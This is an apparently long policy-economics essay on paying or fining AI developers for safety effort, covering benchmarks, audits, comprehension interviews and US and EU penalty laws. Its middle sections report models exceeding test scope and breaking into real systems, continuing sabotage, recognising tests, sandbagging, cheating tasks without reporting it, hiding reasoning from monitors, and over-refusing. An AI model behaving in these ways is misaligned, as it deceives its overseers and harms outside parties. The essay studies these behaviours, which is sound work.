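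One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias that is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. It includes questions such as which of two people is strong, when the text mentions only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks.

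They also found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. A shared scoring method predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. They don't take this as proof that the tests are badly designed, since a concept such as bias may have several parts. Either explanation is a problem for a principal choosing what to pay for, because a high score on one test is weak evidence of a high score on the others.

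*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives an idea of how many parts safety work has. Across 134 models, a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in performance on eight safety benchmarks, and three abilities explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests. Models that scored well on it tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model also refuses harmless requests. A developer paid only for refusals could therefore earn more by making its model refuse too much. The principal can address this by paying for both scores together.

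*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests how well a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. On a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, it would score 0.5, no better than chance.

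How strongly R-Judge scores correlated with capability also depended on the measure. The rank correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 for the equally weighted measure and 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge.

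Wang and colleagues found some evidence that AgentHarm measures more than capability. After they adjusted for general knowledge, its scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation supports AgentHarm as a measure of one part of safety.

All these studies compare different models, but the theory is about how one developer would act if its income depended on the score. Scores on a benchmark could correlate closely with capability across models and still respond strongly to safety work on any one of them. The correlations suggest which scores a developer might be able to raise without much safety work, and a principal would have to test that directly before tying large payments to any of those scores.

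### Fixed pay, separate jobs and limits on other work

If strong incentives for measured work do harm, the simplest remedy is to pay a fixed salary and rely on the agent's own motivation, provided the agent has enough of it. Suppose the satisfaction term in the head of safety's cost is 1 instead of 3.6. Under flat pay, the board gets only 0.56 units of each kind of work. With a perfect audit, the board now does best by setting β at 1. Unmeasured work falls to zero, but measured work rises to 2 units, and the board gains about $33,000. The case for weak incentives is therefore weaker when the agent would do little work under flat pay, unless the unmeasured work is essential, as it was for the builder.

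Another remedy is to divide the work between people. In a model with two identical employees, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should give one of them all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure. The first should have stronger incentives and work harder. An AI company could pay its testing team partly by results and give a fixed salary to the people who decide whether to halt a project. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks. A tester who has to decide whether to pursue something strange is doing both kinds of work at once.

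The employer can also restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured work. Suppose an hour of safety research is worth $300 to the company and raises the researcher's pay by $100. The researcher also has a side project, which is worth $400 an hour to them at the start of each month, and that value falls steadily by $20 for every hour they spend on it. They will spend 15 hours a month on the project, because after that another hour is worth less to them than the $100 they would earn from research. Those 15 hours are worth an average of $250 each, less than the $300 value of the research they replace, so the company should ban the project. If the company could measure the research well enough to pay $250 an hour for it, the researcher would spend only 7.5 hours on the project. Those hours would be worth an average of $325 each, more than the research they replace, so the company should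 allow it.

Restrictions thus substitute for incentive payments where performance is hard to measure, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies. At an AI company, the work that competes with safety is mostly product development. Without having to measure anyone's judgement, the board could stop paying safety staff bonuses for launching on time, and a government could forbid some activities, such as connecting certain experimental systems to the internet.

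Another remedy is to make the agent bear the long-run consequences of its work. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of extra sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to look after it. The chain can therefore reward sales strongly without the franchisee neglecting the rest of the business.

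Liability for accidents can do something similar for an AI developer, because accidents depend on both kinds of safety work. Suppose the agent in the original two-task example with a perfect audit is a risk-neutral company. If liability makes it bear half the value of each unit of both kinds of work, the best additional payment for the audit score falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Measured work stays at 2.56 units, unmeasured work rises from 1.56 to 2.06, and the gain over flat pay rises from $5,600 to about $43,000. This is a strong argument against exempting developers from damages in exchange for certification, because the exemption would remove an incentive for the work that certifiers cannot see.

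### Audits triggered by good results

Some safety work is hard to measure only because measuring it is expensive. A panel of experts could spend weeks reconstructing how a company decided to continue a training run, but no government could do this for every decision. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) proposes making such an audit depend on good performance on easily measured work. The agent then has more reason to do each kind of work if it also does the other.

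Suppose a developer passes a routine test 80% of the time if it does the measurable work and 40% if it does not. It passes an expert review of its judgement 80% of the time if it takes care over its decisions and 20% if it does not. Either kind of effort alone costs $10 million, but both together cost $25 million because doing one makes the other more expensive. The government wants both kinds of effort and can pay bonuses but not impose fines.

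| | Separate bonuses for each check | One bonus for passing both |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus ($m) | 37.5 for the test, 25 for the review | 46.9 |
| Average payment ($m) | 50 | 30 |
| Share of careful developers that need a review | 100% | 80% |

With the single bonus, the government reviews only developers that have passed the test. Taking care over decisions raises the chance of the bonus by 48 percentage points for a developer that also did the measurable work, but by only 24 points for one that did not. The bonus therefore makes the two kinds of work complements, even though they compete for the developer's time.

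This example avoids a difficulty that arises when the agent dislikes risk. An expert review makes the agent's pay less certain, so the review must be attractive enough on average that the agent doesn't do badly on the test to avoid it. Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, finds that this is affordable if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as the agent gets richer. Specifically, its prudence (how strongly uncertainty leads it to prepare for bad outcomes) must be more than three times its risk aversion. This condition holds if utility is pay raised to a power between one half and one, but fails for the cube root and for the constant risk aversion that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. The cost of the review must also fall within a certain range.

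The 2001 paper extends the scheme to an agent with two principals. Shareholders reward a company's managers for financial results, and a regulator inspects the managers' compliance only when those results are good. To earn the reward for a favourable inspection, managers must both make money and follow the rules. This works only if the regulator can see the financial results and the two principals agree on which of them inspects only some of the time.

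Success in one kind of work triggers the audit here because the agent may have achieved it by neglecting another kind. An AI company that passes every standard test while releasing products unusually fast would be a natural candidate for an expert review. The earlier comparison of fines instead favoured auditing developers after accidents, because an accident there was a sign of carelessness in the same work that the audit examined.

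Sinclair-Desgagné and Gabel (1996), in *Environmental Auditing in Management Systems and Public Policy*, apply this reasoning to a manager who divides effort between ordinary business and protecting the environment. The firm always sees its profits and can pay for an environmental audit. They find that the manager's pay should vary more after an audit than without one. If the manager's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion, and the manager is not too risk-averse, the firm should audit when profits are high and pay the manager more on average when it does. If prudence is less than twice risk aversion, the firm should audit when profits are low and pay the manager less on average when it does.

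Introducing audits increases the manager's effort on both the environment and ordinary business, whether the audits follow high or low profits. The manager works harder on the business to earn an audit in the first case and to avoid one in the second. These results are theoretical. Sinclair-Desgagné and Gabel cite surveys from the time suggesting that companies did not explicitly link environmental audits to pay. Sinclair-Desgagné later pointed to an experiment in Delaware and Pennsylvania that used a similar scheme for industrial safety inspections, and called its first results promising.

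## Whether audits and tests reveal safety effort

The calculations so far have used invented pass rates, because nobody knows how often a careless AI developer would pass an audit. Suppose safety effort costs $10 million and a developer that makes the effort passes 95% of the time. By the earlier formula, the smallest bonus that induces effort is about $22 million if half of careless developers pass, and $200 million if 90% do. If a government offered $22 million because it believed half would pass, but 90% actually would, it would get no safety work, because effort would raise the developer's expected income by only $1.1 million.

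### Effort, behaviour in use and behaviour in tests

Most tests of AI systems examine how a model behaves during the test, rather than the developer's work. The tester tries to infer from this how the model will behave when people use it. A government that wants to reward safety effort must also infer, from the model's behaviour in use, how much effort the developer made. Both inferences can fail. A dangerous model may behave well in a test, and a careless developer may end up with a safe model through luck, or because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm.

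In the table below, safety effort raises the chance that a developer's model is safe in use from 50% to 90%. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time. Effort affects the test result only by making the model safer.

| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Careful developer's pass rate | Careless developer's pass rate | Smallest bonus ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.5% | 47.5% | 26.3 |
| 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% | 38.5 |
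| 80% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 167 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | No bonus works |

The difference in pass rates between careful and careless developers equals how much effort raises the chance of a safe model, multiplied by the difference in pass rates between safe and unsafe models. Even a flawless test would leave the bonus at $25 million, because a careless developer still has a 50% chance of producing a safe model. An auditor who examined the work itself, and passed 95% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones, would reduce the bonus to $11.8 million.

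A test can be worth running even if it reveals little about effort. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know how the model will behave, regardless of how much the developer's effort contributed to that behavior. But a test that is good enough for that decision may be a poor basis for a bonus or a fine.

### A finding of low risk

A recent review of Anthropic's safety claims illustrates the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals or taking actions the developer did not intend. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

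METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

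Low risk is a good outcome, but it is weak evidence of effort if a careless developer's models would also have been too limited to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an assessor would find the risk low for 98% of careful developers and 96% of careless ones. That finding has a likelihood ratio of 1.02, and a government that rewarded it would have to offer a bonus of $500 million to induce effort costing $10 million.

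The same finding could become more informative as models improve. Once a model can cause a catastrophe, the risk is low only if the developer has trained it well or contained it. If assessors then found low risk for 80% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones, the bonus would fall to $20 million. This depends on assessors recognising high risk, which Jurkovic and colleagues doubted they could do.

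A developer can also limit its models' capabilities on purpose. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Delay is expensive, so it counts as safety effort. An auditor would find evidence of the delay in the company's decisions and schedules, because a low test score doesn't show whether the developer held the model back or failed to make it more capable.

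In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Monitoring is something a developer does, so this finding is more informative about Anthropic's effort than the overall verdict is.

METR's companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the risks of AI systems doing AI research and also produced a finding about conduct. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That finding bears on whether Anthropic applied its own rule correctly, which doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe was possible at the time.

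### Models that recognise tests

AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to infer from tests how they will behave in real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to make this distinction and behave differently as a result. A model that had this ability and was willing to deceive could look harmless in every test and then act harmfully in real use.

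*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares AI models that behave differently when tested to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company wanting it to. This difference is important for a principal trying to judge effort, because a developer that did very little safety work could pass without having tried to deceive anyone.

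The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models recognised the test. The better behaviour is evidence of safety effort only if it came from improved training.

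Running the test more often would not resolve this. Suppose a newer model stayed within the rules in all 43 runs. A model with the same underlying rate of violations as Mythos 5 would do this in only about one of every 24,000 sets of 43 runs, so chance is an implausible explanation. The tester could be almost certain that the newer model behaves better in the test without knowing why.

In another set of tests, AISI examined whether models would continue an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI similarly advises readers to interpret these figures cautiously, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing. A government that paid for low sabotage rates would have paid the most for Opus 4.7, without knowing how much of the difference came from safety work.

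Capability tests can also mislead. A model might deliberately perform badly and so appear less dangerous than it is, which would undermine an argument that risk is low because capabilities are limited. It might also appear more capable than it is by exploiting a flaw in the task. Every model that AISI tested for this kind of cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably report it when asked.

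Models may also respond to who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same but varied the identity it presented to the model. When models believed they were dealing with employees of an AI company, they tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

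Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to observe models when the models don't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems. For common faults, samples from real use would avoid the gap between how models behave in tests and in use, but faults that could cause a catastrophe are probably too rare to appear in the samples.

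The most direct evidence on pass rates comes from tests on models deliberately made unsafe. If a test is informative, these models should do worse than ordinary ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish released models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. This corresponds to the bottom row of the earlier table, where no bonus works. Tests may work better on the models of careless developers, which could have clumsier faults that are easier to detect. But a principal can't assume this, and would have to run similar trials with the faults that carelessness typically produces to find out.

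### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers often use another AI system to read this reasoning, or a record of the model's actions, and flag anything that looks wrong. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well such monitors can catch problems in a given system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the post, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

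One of these properties is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models that AISI had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers told them to, although this was hard to sustain over very long texts. AISI gave no estimate of how often models control their reasoning in this way in ordinary use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

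AISI still regards monitoring as useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning. But a clean monitoring record becomes weaker evidence of a developer's effort as models become harder to monitor. A developer that watches its models closely will find and fix more problems than one that doesn't if the monitors work well, but both may report finding nothing if the monitors miss most problems.

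Telling AI agents that their written reasoning is monitored can also make it less useful. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. Test scores may similarly become less useful if developers train their models to do well on the tests. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game alignment benchmarks.

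Both examples concern AI models, and a company's managers may respond to scrutiny differently. Still, the examples suggest that a signal can become less informative once consequences depend on it. Holmström's theorem takes the relationship between effort and the signal as given, but this relationship may change if the agent can also influence the signal directly.

A government that tries out an audit with nothing at stake may overestimate how informative the audit will be once money depends on the result. Suppose that 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones pass in the trial, and the government sets a fine of $16.7 million for failing, the smallest that would induce effort at those pass rates. If careless developers then learn to pass 60% of the time, the fine is only half of what it needs to be. The government could keep some tests free of rewards and penalties and compare their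 results with those of the tests that have them. A growing gap would suggest that developers were improving their scores more than their models.

### Judging the quality of safety research

Auditors could avoid some of these problems by looking at the developer's safety research instead of its models. But they would have to tell good research from bad, and the size of the bonus depends heavily on how often they get this right.

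Suppose a judge compares pairs of research proposals, and the government pays a bonus to the developer whose proposal the judge prefers. A developer that spends $10 million on research produces the better proposal of a pair, and one that doesn't produces the worse one. If the judge is right 75% of the time, spending the money raises a developer's chance of winning the bonus from 25% to 75%, so the bonus has to be at least $20 million to cover the expense. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $50 million. If the judge is guessing, no bonus is large enough, because spending the money doesn't change the developer's chance of winning.

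Real audits would probably be easier than this in one respect, because an auditor can look at completed experiments as well as proposals, and results make it easier to judge whether the research was good. But the calculation assumes that effort always leads to better research. In practice, a careful team can spend a year on an idea that fails, which would probably make real audits harder. An auditor may also see some results only second-hand, since Pistillo and colleagues note that AI agents already summarise, filter and analyse the findings of AI evaluations.

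### What auditors can establish

Auditors can answer other questions about a developer much more reliably, because the answers don't depend on how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test. They can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, how many people work on safety, who can access its models, whether its security controls work and whether it keeps proper records.

Records at Anthropic revealed a series of incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests, because an error had left the tests connected to the internet. An auditor could have found that error by checking the connection, without predicting how the models would behave. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but missed some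 transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found the missed transcripts, which included a fourth incident, while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

As with OpenAI's incident count, the number of incidents is by itself weak evidence of effort. The scope of the search is better evidence, because searching takes work and an auditor can verify how much the company did. The example also suggests that preparing for an outside examination can lead a company to find things its own search missed.

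Auditors can also count how much of its AI agents' work a developer has people review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reports that the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' activity for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, at most roughly one in a million of all transcripts. Automated review may catch most problems, so a low figure is not proof of carelessness. But an auditor could confirm the figure and test the automated review by planting problems for it to find.

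Checks on records and procedures can miss that a developer follows its procedures badly. For example, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that auditors who certify developers under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, confirm that management processes exist, but not that the staff understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold the certificate, so it can't help a government tell which of the two does more safety work.

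*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes going further. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, the paper defines four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. From the second level up, outside auditors would spend months at a company examining its AI systems and its governance, risk management, security and safety processes, and could interview staff about how things work in practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is an early step in this direction.

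Interviews matter because documents alone can be useless. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. Such audits would take much longer than many tests do now. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get far less time to study models before release.

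Auditors can check a promise only if it is specific, so they cannot check a promise to manage risks responsibly. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She would like outside investigators to produce new evidence instead of checking companies' existing claims. Her criticism applies less to narrower commitments, such as a promise to run a named test before every release, which a company can clearly break.

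### Testing what the staff understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether anyone at the company understands the work that AI systems now do there, a part of safety effort that records can't show. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or development, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible for it then explain it in a meeting without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis.

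The auditors expect the people responsible to thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process behind it, and to know the main findings well. They don't expect anyone to explain the model's behavior more deeply than the field can. Each key aspect needs at least one responsible person who understands it, but no single person has to understand them all.

If a team fails a comprehension audit, it has to stop developing the audited work, and the company has to hold back any release that depends on that work until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release products. The audit therefore includes an incentive payment, in the form of these penalties.

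Sampling makes this kind of audit more precise at a modest cost. Suppose a developer must spend $10 million to ensure that its staff can explain 95% of their work, and that without this effort they can explain 60%. The table shows the smallest fine that induces the effort as auditors examine more randomly chosen pieces of work.

| Pieces examined | Developer fails the audit if staff cannot explain | Careful developers that fail | Careless developers that fail | Smallest fine ($m) |
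|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That piece | 5% | 40% | 28.6 |
| 5 | Two or more | 2% | 66% | 15.6 |
| 10 | Three or more | 1% | 83% | 12.2 |

Ten interviews bring the fine close to the $10 million that the effort costs, because each one is a new observation of the developer's own work. Repeating a safety test on the same model does not have this effect, because it only measures more precisely how that model behaves in that test.

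The proposal still leaves much of safety effort unexamined. Staff might prepare good explanations of work that they barely checked at the time, although choosing the pieces at random makes this harder. Understanding is also only one part of safety effort. A team could explain a new training method perfectly and still use it on a model that it should not have built.

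## Whether developers' penalties and pay are large enough to matter

In the last example, ten interviews per audit reduced the necessary fine to $12.2 million. US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, allow a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. An audit can replace or support an incentive payment only if the payment exists, so the case for better audits depends partly on how much developers stand to lose.

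### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer saves *S* by skipping some safety work. An audit catches it with probability *p*, and the government then fines it *F*. If the government never fines a careful developer by mistake, doing the work pays only if

*pF* ≥ *S*

Let *S* be $100 million. A fine of $1 million fails even if the audit catches every violation, because the developer still comes out $99 million ahead. A fine of $600 million works if the audit catches at least one violation in six.

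A large developer could plausibly save $100 million by doing less safety work, because safety work delays releases. If a new model will earn $10 billion a year, a four-day delay postpones more than $100 million of revenue, although the company may recover some of it later.

A fine also deters less if it comes late. A developer that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a $600 million fine due in five years as a cost of $373 million today. The audit would then have to catch 27% of violations instead of 17%.

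### What developers face now

The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Measure | Main duty | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | None | $1m per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | None | $1m, then $3m per violation | State Attorney General |
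| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Every year from 2028 | $1m, then $3m per violation | State Attorney General |
| Virginia HB 797 | None for developers | None | None | – |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | None every year, but the Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums, report serious incidents | Every year, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | $1m per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating states |
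| White House accord | Set up internal controls and hire an auditor | Yes, with no date for finishing | None | – |

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies its main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It penalises them for not publishing a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk, not reporting a serious incident, or not following their own framework. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine equals about 17 hours of revenue.

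*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that under the law the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices, because they have most of the expertise, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. But fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. If Cotra is right that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, courts will rarely be able to recognise when a developer has broken such a promise.

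New York's penalties, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), cover the same four failures and start on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment lowered the limit for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later one from $30 million to $3 million. California's legislature also cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records. Even the original amounts would not have deterred a developer from skipping $100 million of work.

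Lawyers disagree about how much the reduced penalties matter. Commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest" and says the governor pressed hard to lower them. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls them "still substantial". Both can be right because some duties cost developers much more than others. If an incident report costs $200,000 to prepare, a $1 million fine is enough to make developers file it as long as the state catches at least one missing report in five. So the fines may be large enough to get developers to file documents, but they are far too small to motivate the safety work the documents describe.

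### The Illinois audit

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Attorney General. The Act penalises a developer for not having an audit but has no separate penalty for a bad result. However, breaking the framework is a violation, so an auditor who finds a breach gives the Attorney General grounds for a fine.

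In the deterrence condition, the Illinois audit therefore raises *p*, the chance of catching a breach, but does not change *F*, the fine. Even if the audit raised that chance from 10% to 90%, the expected fine for a first violation would rise from $100,000 to $900,000, adding at most $800,000 to the incentive. For fines to cancel a saving of $100 million, a developer would have to commit 34 violations, and the state would have to catch every one and impose the maximum fine each time.

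The audit requirement could have the same weakness. A developer that skips its first audit risks a $1 million fine, but a thorough audit that keeps a team inside the company for months could cost more. The developer also avoids whatever the auditor would have found. The publicity or the risk of tougher legislation, rather than the fine, would probably deter a large company from defying the law so openly.

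The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders only a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether the state should develop a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. Like California's SB 813, it does not require developers to hire such an organisation. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill to follow in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

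### Fines that grow with revenue or with time

The European Union's fines are the only ones now in force that could plausibly satisfy the condition for a large developer. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which satisfies the condition if the Commission catches one violation in six. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, which puts its maximum fine at more than $10 billion.

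The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, although companies have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. It can fine a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, withholding information, or refusing access to a model that it wants to evaluate. Because refusing an evaluation could cost a company as much as failing one, these evaluations have more force than the Illinois audit.

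These are maximum fines, but developers will respond to the fines they expect. The Commission has to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. If the $20 billion company expects to pay a tenth of the maximum, the fine is $60 million, which is too small to make the safety effort worthwhile however good the audit is.

The main penalty in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million limit as California's, but the text in the U.S. House of Representatives counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. A breach that lasts 100 days could cost $100 million, and one that lasts a year could cost $365 million, which would deter the developer if the government caught 27% of such breaches. The daily count makes far more difference than the tenfold cuts in New York and California did. It raises the penalty less for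 brief violations, such as one rushed decision to release a model.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the annual audit would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess their safety work continually. That organisation would have to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how far a developer could protect itself by promising little.

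The assessor could trigger a suspension, which could cost a developer much more than a fine. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order could last 45 days. A suspension of that length would cost a model that earns $10 billion a year about $1.2 billion in revenue, so about an 8% chance of it would offset a saving of $100 million. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. But the Secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, and most careless safety work would never meet that standard.

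The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors are targeting laws like those of California, New York and Illinois with this clause. Its prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. When OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, it backed a federal mandate for outside assessment for the first time, according to CBS News.

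### Payments that no law sets

The six companies in the White House accord have promised audits that carry no legal penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Because no fine depends on the results, *F* is zero, and even a perfect audit gives a reluctant company no reason to work harder.

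Investors and customers may supply the missing financial incentive. If a company is worth $500 billion, an audit finding that lowers its value by 0.1% costs its shareholders $500 million. That is 500 times the maximum first fine in Illinois, and enough to deter a developer from skipping $100 million of work if the audit caught one violation in five. Shareholders in other industries react to bad news about safety. Boeing's shares fell by about 8% on the first trading day after a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in January 2024.

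Whether a developer's customers and investors would react to an AI audit depends on who bears the harm. In a 2005 paper, Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied US companies accused of breaking environmental rules. The companies lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost, so there was little sign of a separate loss of reputation. In 2008, Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found that companies caught misstating their accounts suffered a loss of reputation more than seven times as large as their legal penalties. The likely reason for the difference is that false accounts hurt the people who deal with the company, who then trust it less. Pollution mostly hurts other people, and customers can keep buying the product.

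AI developers can cause both kinds of harm. A developer whose model leaks customers' data should lose a lot of business. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to pollution. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told the public that the incident had not affected customer data or its products. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets on its platform. OpenAI's customers therefore had little reason of their own to leave. Reputation probably works best against the everyday failures that customers notice, and worst against risks to outsiders, the main concern of the frontier AI laws.

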